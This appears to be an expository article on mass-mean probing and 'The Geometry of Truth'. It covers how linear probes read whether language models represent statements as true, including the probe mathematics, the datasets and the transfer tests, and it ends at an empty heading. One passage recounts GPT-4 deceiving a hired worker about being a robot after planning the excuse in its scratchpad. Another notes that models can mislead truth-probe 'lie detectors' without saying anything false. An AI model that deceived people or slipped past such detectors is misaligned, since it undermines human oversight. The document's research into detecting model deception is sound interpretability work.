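# Mass-mean probing and "The Geometry of Truth" in language models

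## The question, the datasets and the first evidence of linear structure

Mass-mean probing tests whether a large language model internally represents which statements are true. A researcher runs many true and false sentences through the model and records its internal state for each one as a list of numbers. Subtracting the average of the false group from the average of the true group gives a direction in the space of internal states. Marks and Tegmark (2024) argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that in large enough models, such a direction tracks whether simple factual statements are true.

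Marks and Tegmark slightly narrowed their claims between versions of *The Geometry of Truth*. In the abstract of the 2023 workshop poster, they claimed that language models in general represent truth linearly and that mass-mean probing generalizes better than other probing techniques. In the 2024 version, they limited the first claim to models "at sufficient scale". They also claimed that mass-mean probes generalize about as well as other probes, but find directions that have more influence on the model's outputs.

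### Reading a model from the inside

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the smallest model of Meta's open-weight LLaMA-2 family, which most of this work uses, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vectors to compute an output, which it adds to them. The running total for each token is called the residual stream, and here, an activation is its value at one token and one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

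Information in these models travels only forwards along the text. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that in "The earth is round", the vector at "The" cannot depend on how the sentence ends, while the vector at "round" can depend on the whole sentence. The place to look for a judgement about the whole statement is therefore near its end.

The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total counts as "true". The weights form a vector θ with as many entries as the activation x, and the total is the dot product θ·x, so a probe is both a classifier and a direction. Because a probe this simple can do very little computation itself, if it works, the information was already accessible in the activation. The broader idea that models store high-level concepts as directions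 is called the "linear representation hypothesis", which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024) aims to make precise.

Asking a model whether something is true is not always enough, because models sometimes output things that, on other evidence, they have the information to reject. Welsh's transcript *The Geometry of Truth*, which shares the paper's title, records Marks giving two examples. In the first, Anthropic's Claude described at length what to expect from a date with a Sagittarius, then answered that horoscopes aren't real when Marks asked whether any of it was true. In the second, a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment and was not a robot, after writing in its private scratchpad that it should make up an excuse. The scratchpad revealed the deception, but Marks wanted a method that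 would work without one, for a future in which people judge AI systems by results (a box of cheap T-shirts, in Marks's example) and cannot see what the systems did to get them.

Truth probes have since become a common kind of "lie detector" for models. That label overstates what they can detect, because a speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably mislead in this way.

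### What earlier probes had found by 2023

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, suggested that a model trained only to predict the next token might represent whether statements are true because this helps with prediction. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that people once believed this, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by text about the other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer transformer in which such a representation forms. They trained it on data where true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The network first memorized individual facts, then over a longer stretch of training learned to separate true from false linearly, which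 lowered its prediction error.

Azaria and Mitchell's evidence came from 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network, not a linear probe, on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. Prompting one of the models with a few labelled examples and asking it directly whether a sentence was true gave at most 56% accuracy.

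Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), presents each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It then fits a linear probe so that the probabilities for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, behave like those of a statement and its opposite. The training loss for each pair is (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², which pushes the two towards summing to one, plus min(p⁺, p⁻)², which keeps the probe from giving 0.5 every time. Across five models CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model held steady. Accuracy was much lower,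 at about 62%, on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the design now standard for chatbots.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest precursor to mass-mean probing. They probed individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe on the best head in LLaMA-7B reached 83.3% accuracy. They then shifted the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes in the "truthful" direction while the model wrote its answers. This raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. One of the directions they compared ran from the average false activation to the average truthful one, and they called shifting activations along it "mass mean shift".

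Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier generalized poorly to negated sentences. They rebuilt it on a larger LLaMA model, where it scored 81% to 83% on a held-out set of scientific facts. On negated versions of those facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), the same kind of classifier scored between 37% and 41%, which is below chance. When they added the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

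CCS did no better in their tests, at 50% to 57%, but in this case they could see why. In the model's last layer, the CCS probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each group were true. The probe had found a direction for the word "not", which satisfies the CCS penalty almost perfectly because exactly one sentence in every pair contains a negation.

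The below-chance scores are hard to explain as noise. A classifier that does well on affirmative sentences but gets negated ones backwards has probably learned a feature that correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones. This could mean either that the models lacked a general representation of truth or that the training data didn't distinguish truth from features that correlate with it.

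### The statements

Marks and Tegmark took the second possibility seriously and began with the data. In Welsh's transcript, Marks complained about the material earlier researchers had used, such as the sentence "footballs are spherical", which was labelled false, presumably by someone thinking of American football. He and Tegmark wanted sentences so plain that the models would almost certainly have the relevant knowledge. Each dataset keeps to one topic and one template, and the variety comes from using different datasets.

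| Dataset | Statements | Example or template |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 1,496 | "The city of Baghdad is in China." (false) |
| neg_cities | 1,496 | The same sentences with "not" |
| sp_en_trans | 354 | "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'." (true) |
| neg_sp_en_trans | 354 | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'." (true) |
| larger_than | 1,980 | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." (false) |
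| smaller_than | 1,980 | "X is smaller than Y." |
| cities_cities_conj | 1,500 | "It is the case both that A and that B." |
| cities_cities_disj | 1,500 | "It is the case either that A or that B." |
| companies_true_false | 1,200 | "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg." (true) |
| common_claim_true_false | 4,450 | "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable." (true) |
| counterfact_true_false | 31,960 | "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish." (true) |
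| likely | 10,000 | Nonfactual text with a likely or unlikely last token |

A good deal of the care went into removing shortcuts. Every city has more than 500,000 inhabitants and shares its name with no other city on the list. Each appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one, and wrong countries turn up as often as they do in the true sentences, so that a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through the translations by hand and deleted words with several good renderings. In the conjunctions each half is true with probability 1/√2, about 71%. That makes the whole sentence true half the time without any correlation between the halves. (Uncontroversial is a hard standard to meet all the same. One of the paper's sample true sentences places Sevastopol in Ukraine, and Russia has claimed that city since 2014.)

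The number comparisons use numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. With smaller numbers included, differences in size would have obscured everything else in the plots, because LLaMA-13B represents size on an uneven scale, with one and ten much further apart than fifty and sixty.

Marks and Tegmark adapted the three uncurated datasets (companies, common_claim and counterfact) from other researchers. The companies sentences come from Azaria and Mitchell. Some uncurated statements are ambiguous or badly formed, which Marks valued as a guard against researchers fooling themselves with data they built.

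### Truth, belief and probable text

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean only the truth or falsehood of a declarative factual sentence. This excludes correct answers to questions, insincere statements such as "I like that plan", and false sentences that a model writes because the user asked for a wrong answer.

Even within that scope, Marks and Tegmark's datasets cannot separate truth from some closely related properties. Nearly every true sentence in them is also uncontroversial and widely believed, at least among educated people. A probe that had found "true and commonly believed" would therefore get the same score as one that had found "true". Levinstein and Herrmann had argued that this is a problem in principle, because training a probe requires labels, and the sentences people can label confidently are mostly those on which they agree. Cleaner data does not solve this problem, and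 Marks and Tegmark did not try to distinguish the two properties.

"The Geometry of Truth" does try to rule out probability as an explanation. Language models are trained to predict likely text, and true sentences are often likely, so a supposed truth direction might only separate expected text from unexpected text. The concern is well founded for the cities data, where a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it correlate at r = .85, and for the translations, where r = .95. Negation reverses the correlation, to −.63 for the negated cities and −.89 for the negated translations. For example, the model rates France as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false.

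A probe that detected only probability would therefore do well on the translations but mislabel most of their negations. This control requires both affirmative and negated sentences, because truth and probability remain correlated in the affirmative cities statements.

The likely dataset also helps separate truth from probability. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B generate passages of up to 100 tokens, then ended each with either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. One passage with an unlikely ending is a programmer's question that ends "I have installed python 3.7 together". These passages have no meaningful truth value, so a probe trained on them can learn about probability but not about truth.

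### Locating the relevant activations

A model with dozens of layers produces an activation for every token at every layer, and most of these have nothing to do with whether a statement is true. To decide which activations to study, Marks and Tegmark used activation patching, in which they copied an activation from one run of the model into another and observed how the output changed.

"The Geometry of Truth" describes an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B that used two prompts. Both began with two labeled examples, one placing Tokyo in Japan (TRUE) and one placing Hanoi in Poland (FALSE), and ended with a third statement for the model to label. This statement placed Chicago in Canada in the first prompt and Toronto in Canada in the second, so the correct label changed from FALSE to TRUE. The researchers ran the Toronto prompt and saved all its activations. They then ran the Chicago prompt repeatedly,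 each time replacing the activation at one token and one layer with its saved Toronto counterpart and letting the later layers compute as usual. After each replacement, they recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE). A larger difference meant that the replaced activation mattered more to the answer.

Most swaps had little effect, and those with a large effect fell into three groups. Group (a) is over the city's name in the earlier layers and probably only encodes which city it is. Group (b) is over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Group (c) is at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Its activations hold the finished prediction, since decoding them directly gives words like "true" and "TRUE". The 2023 version found the same pattern in the older LLaMA-13B with a translation prompt. In that prompt "uno" was translated as "floor", and the swapped-in activations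 came from a version with "one" instead.

Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that the group (b) states store the statement's truth value, because the position suits a summary of the whole sentence and swapping these states shifts the answer. This is a sensible guess, but patching alone cannot establish it. The saved activation comes from a run with a different city as well as a different truth value, so the answer could also have shifted towards TRUE because the activation at the full stop encoded the city "Toronto" or the fact that the city and country belong together. Testing the hypothesis requires a narrower intervention that shifts group (b) along a probe's direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

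LLaMA-2-7B and 13B both gather information at the end of the sentence in this way. LLaMA-2-70B does so for the cities but not for the Spanish translations, so the case for looking for truth at the full stop is weaker for that model.

### Separation within a single dataset

Having found where to look, Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations from the latest layer of group (b), which for LLaMA-2-13B was layer 15 at the full stop. This time they left out the worked examples and input only the statements, so that nothing in the prompt mentioned truth.

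Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Plotting each activation by its position along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional picture of a space with thousands of dimensions.

For the 13B and 70B models, the curated datasets split visibly into a true cluster and a false one. The plots are persuasive because PCA doesn't use the labels. A trained probe can use any pattern in thousands of dimensions that fits its labels, whereas here the separation appears along the directions in which the data vary most. In the 2023 version, Marks and Tegmark also removed the top few components and found that a linear probe could then barely distinguish true statements from false ones. The plots show nothing useful in the early layers, but the clusters separate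 quickly in the early-middle layers, and somewhat later for complex sentences such as the conjunctions.

These plots depend heavily on how the datasets were curated. PCA shows whatever varies most, and when every sentence in a dataset has the same template and topic, truth is one of the few things that vary. The companies sentences follow three templates, and their plot shows three clusters, one for each template. The choice of token matters because it also affects what varies most. At the last word of the statement, instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes sort sentences by that word, so true and false sentences ending in "China" cluster together. The clean plots are therefore good evidence that the larger models represent something aligned with truth in these sentences, but much weaker evidence of how prominent it would be in ordinary, varied text.

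A plot of one dataset cannot show which feature separates the true statements from the false ones. Every true sentence in cities pairs a city with its own country, so a feature for "close association" between two names would produce the same two clusters. Marks and Tegmark raise this possibility, and the negated sentences provide some evidence for it. At layer 12 of the 13B model, the direction that separates true from false cities statements is almost at right angles to the direction that separates true from false negations.

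## How mass-mean probing works and how it differs from logistic regression

Many directions can separate the same two clusters, so a clean plot does not settle which of them to call the truth direction. Mass-mean probing picks the line that joins the centres of the clusters. If μ⁺ is the average activation of the true training statements and μ⁻ the average of the false ones, the mass-mean direction is

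δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Computing δ needs no optimization. The name "mass-mean probing" comes from the "mass mean shift" of Li and colleagues. Many later papers call δ the difference in means.

### Two probes from one direction

Marks and Tegmark turned δ into a classifier in two ways. The plain probe is

p(x) = σ(δᵀx)

where δᵀx is the dot product of δ with the activation x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 counts as "true". The corrected probe is

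p(x) = σ(δᵀΣ⁻¹x)

where Σ is the within-class covariance. To compute Σ, subtract μ⁺ from every true activation and μ⁻ from every false one, then record how each pair of coordinates varies together in what is left. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, takes weight away from directions along which statements with the same label already differ a lot.

Marks and Tegmark used the corrected probe only when the training and test statements came from the same dataset, training on a random 80% and testing on the rest. They used the plain probe on every other dataset. Σ describes how the training statements vary, and statements with another template and topic may vary differently.

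Marks and Tegmark centred the activations by subtracting their mean instead of giving either probe a bias term (a constant added to the score). Centring puts the boundary between "true" and "false" in the middle of the data, which works because about half the statements in their datasets are true. If 90% were true, the overall mean would lie close to the centre of the true cluster, and the boundary would cut through that cluster.

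### The case against logistic regression

Logistic regression also produces a probe of the form σ(θᵀx), but it searches for the θ that makes the correct labels most probable. Marks and Tegmark object that this θ can miss the truth direction even when nothing else in the data correlates with truth. They imagine a model that represents truth along one direction and another feature f, which varies independently of truth, along a second direction that is not at right angles to the first. Because the directions overlap, a change in f also moves an activation along the truth direction, so the best classifier tilts away from that direction to cancel the interference. Such overlap may be typical, since under the "superposition" hypothesis networks store more features than they have dimensions.

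A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Let the true activations centre on (1, 0) and the false ones on (−1, 0), so that δ = (2, 0), and let

Σ = [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]]

This covariance results if f moves activations along (1, 1) with variance 1 and each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 0.1. Its inverse is [[1.1, −1], [−1, 1.1]] divided by 0.21, so the corrected vector Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1.1, −1), which is about 42° from δ.

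The second coordinate averages zero in both groups, so by itself it carries no information about truth. The corrected probe still gives it almost as much weight as the first, because it measures f, and subtracting it removes most of what f added to the first coordinate. Take a false statement with f = 2 and ignore the noise. Its activation is (−1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 2). The plain probe's score is 2 × 1 = 2, which wrongly classifies the statement as true. The corrected score is proportional to 1.1 × 1 − 2 = −0.9, which classifies it as false.

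If both groups are Gaussian and equally large, a probe with weight vector w has accuracy Φ(wᵀδ / (2√(wᵀΣw))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives Φ(0.95), or about 83%, for the plain probe and Φ(2.29), or about 99%, for the corrected one.

But the groups differ only along δ. Adding the corrected vector (1.1, −1) to a false activation is the same as adding 1.05δ and subtracting (1, 1), so it changes truth by slightly more than the full gap and also lowers f by one standard deviation. The corrected vector is therefore worse than δ for changing truth alone, even though it classifies better. Shifting a model's activations along each vector can test whether this holds outside the example.

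The example also shows why the correction is risky on new data. Suppose truth has the same direction in a second dataset, but the feature that varies there lies along (1, −1) instead of (1, 1). The plain probe still scores 83%, but the corrected vector from the first dataset amplifies the interference instead of cancelling it, and its accuracy drops to about 70%.

Real activations do show the tilt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models represent the precedence of conflicting instructions, compares all three methods on Llama-3.1-8B. When activations are plotted along the plain mean difference, the leftover variation runs diagonally, partly in line with the probe. With the corrected probe or logistic regression it does not. (The three plots come from different layers, so the method is not the only thing that changes between them.)

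Using the plain mean difference without adjusting for covariance can reduce accuracy substantially. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The plain mean difference reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best covariance-adjusted direction. The loss is probably smaller on Marks and Tegmark's curated data, because sentences about cities built from one template vary in far fewer ways than the TruthfulQA answers and Yelp reviews used in these tests.

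### Why the corrected probe and logistic regression agree

In the example, logistic regression with unlimited data would also find the direction (1.1, −1). Marks and Tegmark prove more generally that if the true and false activations are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, logistic regression's direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which is the corrected probe's direction.

The proof changes coordinates to simplify the problem. It centres the data so that the classes have means +δ/2 and −δ/2, then multiplies every activation by W = Σ^(−1/2). This step, called whitening, turns both stretched clouds into round ones with variance 1 in every direction. By symmetry, the best direction for separating two round clouds of equal size runs from one centre to the other, along Wδ. The score of an activation x is then (Wδ)ᵀ(Wx). Since W is symmetric and W² = Σ⁻¹, the score equals δᵀΣ⁻¹x in the original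 coordinates.

If the classes are also equally common, the corrected probe gives the exact probability that a statement is true. The log of the ratio between the two Gaussian densities at x is δᵀΣ⁻¹x, and σ converts log odds into a probability.

As a classifier, the corrected probe is Fisher's linear discriminant, which dates from 1936 and maximizes the variance between classes relative to the variance within them. Marks and Tegmark add the idea of keeping δ itself as the candidate for the model's truth feature and treating Σ⁻¹ as a separate adjustment for reading it.

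The theorem assumes unlimited data, but every true/false training set in *The Geometry of Truth* has fewer than 4,000 statements, while even the smallest model's activations have 4,096 dimensions. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse, so any practical version of the corrected probe needs a substitute for Σ⁻¹. Sadeghi and Becker, for instance, add a constant to the diagonal of Σ. As that constant grows, the probe's direction turns back towards δ.

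Although the two methods are closely related, a logistic regression probe trained on little data, such as a thousand sentences, can differ from the corrected mass-mean probe. If a flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly, unregularized logistic regression approaches the boundary with the widest margin on both sides. That boundary depends on the few statements nearest to it and need not match Σ⁻¹δ.

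### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists had already encountered the same problem with classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a "filter", the weights that extract a signal from the data, from an "activation pattern", which is how strongly the signal appears in each measurement channel. In its simplest example, one electrode picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second electrode's reading removes the heartbeat. A surgeon who took large weights as a sign of relevant tissue would wrongly conclude that the second location carries the brain signal.

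Haufe and colleagues also show that multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data converts it into the matching pattern. In the two-dimensional example, Σ times (1.1, −1) is (0.21, 0), which points along δ. Using the covariance of all the data instead of Σ changes only the length. Logistic regression's weights are a filter and δ is the matching pattern, so reading the weights as "the truth direction" mistakes a filter for a pattern, as the surgeon did.

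They tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels and a known true pattern. The weights of three logistic regression variants correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76. The converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99, and so did the plain covariance between each channel and the class label. With two classes, that covariance is proportional to δ, so the simulation in effect tested the mass-mean direction. However, the simulated distractor was independent of the class label, which is the favourable case for δ.

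Patterns also varied less than filters from one simulated dataset to the next. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, comparing directions estimated on two halves of the same data. For English text in one small model, the agreement between halves was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for logistic regression weights. For Yoruba, it was close to zero with either method. The logistic probes used one fixed regularization strength, and layers were not chosen to suit them, so tuning might narrow the gap.

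### What erasing a concept requires

The mean difference δ has a special status even when the data are not Gaussian. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function, if and only if the classes have the same mean. With two classes, a linear edit therefore removes all linearly available information about the class exactly when it reduces δ to zero.

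In the running example, projecting out δ leaves only the second coordinate, whose average is the same in both groups, and accuracy falls to 50%. Projecting out logistic regression's direction (1.1, −1) leaves a gap between the averages, so a newly trained linear probe still scores about 68%. Belrose and colleagues' own method makes the smallest edit that works. For two classes, it uses both vectors, subtracting a multiple of δ proportional to the corrected probe's score.

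The theorem does not guarantee that all trace of the concept is gone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when the averages are equal, a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC, which depends on how pairs of examples rank and not on expected loss. Fel, Kowal and colleagues found in a vision model that information can also survive in the covariance, where a quadratic classifier recovers it (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026).

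EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the erasure work, extended the argument to shifting activations. The weight vector of any linear predictor that beats a constant guess has a positive dot product with δ, so adding δ to the activations raises the predictor's score. Shifting in any other direction would lower the score of some such predictor. This makes δ the safe choice if a model detects truth through an unknown linear predictor of this kind. The same holds if the labels are noisy or the model tracks a related concept instead of truth. But the result guarantees only the sign of the effect, which could be very weak, and doesn't establish which concept the shift acts on.

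### When δ is the truth direction

Everything in the case for δ as a truth direction rests on the premise that the other feature is unrelated to truth in the training data. Suppose an activation is the sum of a truth component, a component for f along a vector θ_f, and noise that averages out. Subtracting the averages gives

δ = θ_truth + (average f among true statements − average f among false ones) × θ_f

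where θ_truth is the full step from false to true. So δ equals the truth direction when f has the same average in both groups. If the averages differ, δ contains f as well, and more data will not help.

In the two-dimensional example, if f averages 0.5 among true statements and −0.5 among false ones, δ becomes (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1), which is about 18° away from the truth direction. Haufe and colleagues' conversion doesn't remove this error, since it turns the corrected vector back into the same (3, 1). Writing about brain data, they say that no method of this family can separate correlated components.

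As a classifier, the plain probe is more sensitive to f than the corrected probe in this example. Its score changes by 4 when f rises by one unit and by 6 when a statement goes from false to true. With the corrected vector, now proportional to (2.3, −1.9), the score changes by 0.4 and 4.6 respectively. The correction can reduce the influence of f because f still varies among statements with the same label. A confounder that never varies within a label adds nothing to Σ, so the corrected probe cannot discount it either.

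The reliability of δ therefore depends mostly on how the researchers built the data. The cities dataset balances cities and countries across true and false sentences, so the subtraction cancels what the model represents about the city alone and nearly cancels what it represents about the country alone. The subtraction does not cancel what the model represents about how closely the two names are associated, because close association correlates with truth throughout the dataset. Negated sentences reverse that pattern, so Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on statements together with their opposites.

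## Transfer tests: does a probe trained on some statements work on others?

A probe could score perfectly on statements about cities by detecting which cities go with which countries, but that would not help it classify statements about Spanish vocabulary. Marks and Tegmark therefore tested each probe on datasets outside its training data.

"The Geometry of Truth" uses five training sets: `cities` alone, `cities` with `neg_cities`, `larger_than` alone, `larger_than` with `smaller_than`, and the nonfactual passages in `likely`. The paper trains a logistic regression probe and a mass-mean probe on each set. CCS needs pairs of opposite statements, so the paper uses it only on the two combined sets. It tests the probes on all the true/false datasets, curated and uncurated, in LLaMA-2-7B, 13B and 70B.

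In the 2023 version, Marks and Tegmark centred each dataset on its own mean, which makes the test a little easier than it sounds. If the translation sentences are shifted from the cities sentences in activation space, centring removes that shift, so a probe needs the right direction but not the right cut-off. A single statement from an unknown source can't be centred this way because there is no dataset mean to subtract.

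In the two larger models, probes trained on larger_than and smaller_than together classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with all three training methods. This is the paper's most impressive transfer result, because a statement like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" shares no topic or template with a sentence about the meaning of "silla". The probes are also very unlikely to have learned to detect probable text, since truth and probability are roughly uncorrelated in the number comparisons. Probes trained on the likely dataset did well on the translations too, but they did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

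Probes also transferred better between datasets in larger models. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models represent more general concepts. Larger models contain more factual knowledge, but that alone would not make a direction found in one dataset work in another.

Mass-mean probing had no clear advantage in the transfer tests. Its average lead in the 2023 version was slight, and in the 2024 results it matched the other methods in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B and did worse in 7B. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why, in the 70B model, mass-mean probes trained on cities with neg_cities performed poorly, although those trained on number comparisons performed well.

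### Why datasets disagree about the direction

Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. Adding neg_cities to cities helped mostly with the negated translations, which might only mean that the probe had now seen the word "not". Adding smaller_than to larger_than is more interesting because it improved accuracy on datasets unlike either.

In 2023 Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations for why the directions from different datasets often don't align. The model might have no truth direction, only features that happen to correlate with truth. It might represent truth separately for each type of statement. Or it might have one truth direction plus other features whose correlation with truth varies between datasets. They favoured the third explanation.

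Write the mass-mean direction for affirmative statements as t + a and the one for negated statements as t − a. The shared part is t. The part that changes sign is a, which could be the "close association" between a city and its own country, since negation reverses its link with truth. The dot product of the two directions is

(t + a)·(t − a) = |t|² − |a|²

The cross terms cancel, so this holds whatever the angle between t and a. The two directions are broadly opposite if a is longer than t, at right angles if the lengths are equal, and broadly aligned if t is longer.

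When a plain mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements scores negated ones, the same number is the average score of the true negated statements minus the average score of the false ones. When this number is negative, the probe gets negations backwards, as Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers did.

Pooling equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements averages t + a and t − a, which leaves t. Number comparisons work the same way. In LLaMA-13B, the directions for larger_than and smaller_than were nearly opposite, which makes sense if a represents the difference in size between the two numbers. Combining the two datasets cancels that component.

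The vector t may represent truth because it also works on statements that weren't used to compute it, such as the translations. Being able to compute t and a doesn't prove this, since you can take half the sum and half the difference of any two vectors.

### The polarity part fades in later layers

In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for cities and neg_cities were opposed in early layers, then at right angles, and eventually aligned. This means that a starts out longer than t, but t becomes longer in later layers. They suggest that the model first computes something like close association and only later a more abstract feature that tracks truth in both datasets.

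*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) identified a two-dimensional subspace that separates true and false statements in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. One direction tracks truth in general, and the other reverses when a statement is negated. A classifier built on the general direction detected simple lies with 95% accuracy. For more realistic lies, the abstract reports 82% accuracy, while the conference slides report 93.8% on lies that the model itself produced in 52 scenarios.

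Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the computation rather than a fixed property of the model. They trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction, whose share was falling.

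Poulis and colleagues found that transfer depended heavily on the layer. They measured it with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on cities was almost perfect on cities from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on the negated sentences was close to 0, meaning that it almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well. High accuracy on the training topic is therefore very weak evidence that a layer is a good choice for a truth probe.

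In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models, so the researchers attributed the failures to the weaker models rather than to the probes.

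But they tested each model at one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two parts evenly balanced in the instruction-tuned version. Some of those failures might disappear a few layers later.

Small models may lag behind larger ones even at a similar relative depth. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B halfway through its 28 layers. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction scored 0.954. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If the gap between true and false is equally large for both kinds of statement, the component that flips under negation (*a*) is about 1.6 times as long as the component that doesn't (*t*).

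Vicidomini also ran a method that finds the dominant direction among true-minus-false differences, without labels for which pairs contained a negation. The result was very close to the polarity direction (cosine 0.959). This is expected, because in a mixture of t + a and t − a, the dominant direction follows whichever of t and a is longer. Mixing in negations therefore helps averaging methods such as mass-mean probing, but can mislead methods that follow the largest variation.

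### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Statements about city locations and Spanish vocabulary only require the model to recall a fact. Poulis and colleagues used the same city facts in harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." With two cities in the list, probes still reached an AUROC of about 1.0, presumably because the model can check both cities without counting. A probe trained on two-city statements scored only 0.57 on five-city statements, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city statements. Most of the drop occurred when the list grew from two cities to three.

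Arithmetic gave a similar result. The truth of equations became readable at later layers than the truth of city facts, and true and false equations separated cleanly only when they had a single operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52". A probe trained on these single-operation equations worked very well on simple statements about cities, with a mean AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. It did much worse on equations with two operations, and worse still on those with three. Training on two-operation equations didn't solve the problem for three-operation ones, where the AUROC stayed below 0.65.

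Some of these failures may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge rather than a flaw in the truth direction, because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the harder questions. A model of 8 billion parameters that has to judge "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" without writing anything down may not know whether it is true, in which case there is nothing for a probe to find. The five-city statements are stronger evidence against the truth direction, because a probe trained on them finds a signal that the simpler probe misses. A probe with only two classes also cannot show when a model has not classified a statement as either true or false. Poulis and colleagues mention that *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) challenged the two-class setup and proposed probes with more classes.

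The prompt also affects transfer. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For simple facts, adding these instructions made the probe direction almost orthogonal to the one for bare statements, though changing the wording of the instructions had little effect on the direction. In the Llama models, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to city facts with the instructions, reaching a mean AUROC of 1.0 for single-operation arithmetic.

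One of their controls suggests a reason. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions went back to resembling those for bare statements. So the change may have less to do with asking about truth than with reading the activation at a point where the model is about to reply. At that point a probe could be detecting the coming "yes" or "no". (Unrelated text before the statement, with "Answer:" kept, also moved the directions, but less.)

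### One shared direction or many?

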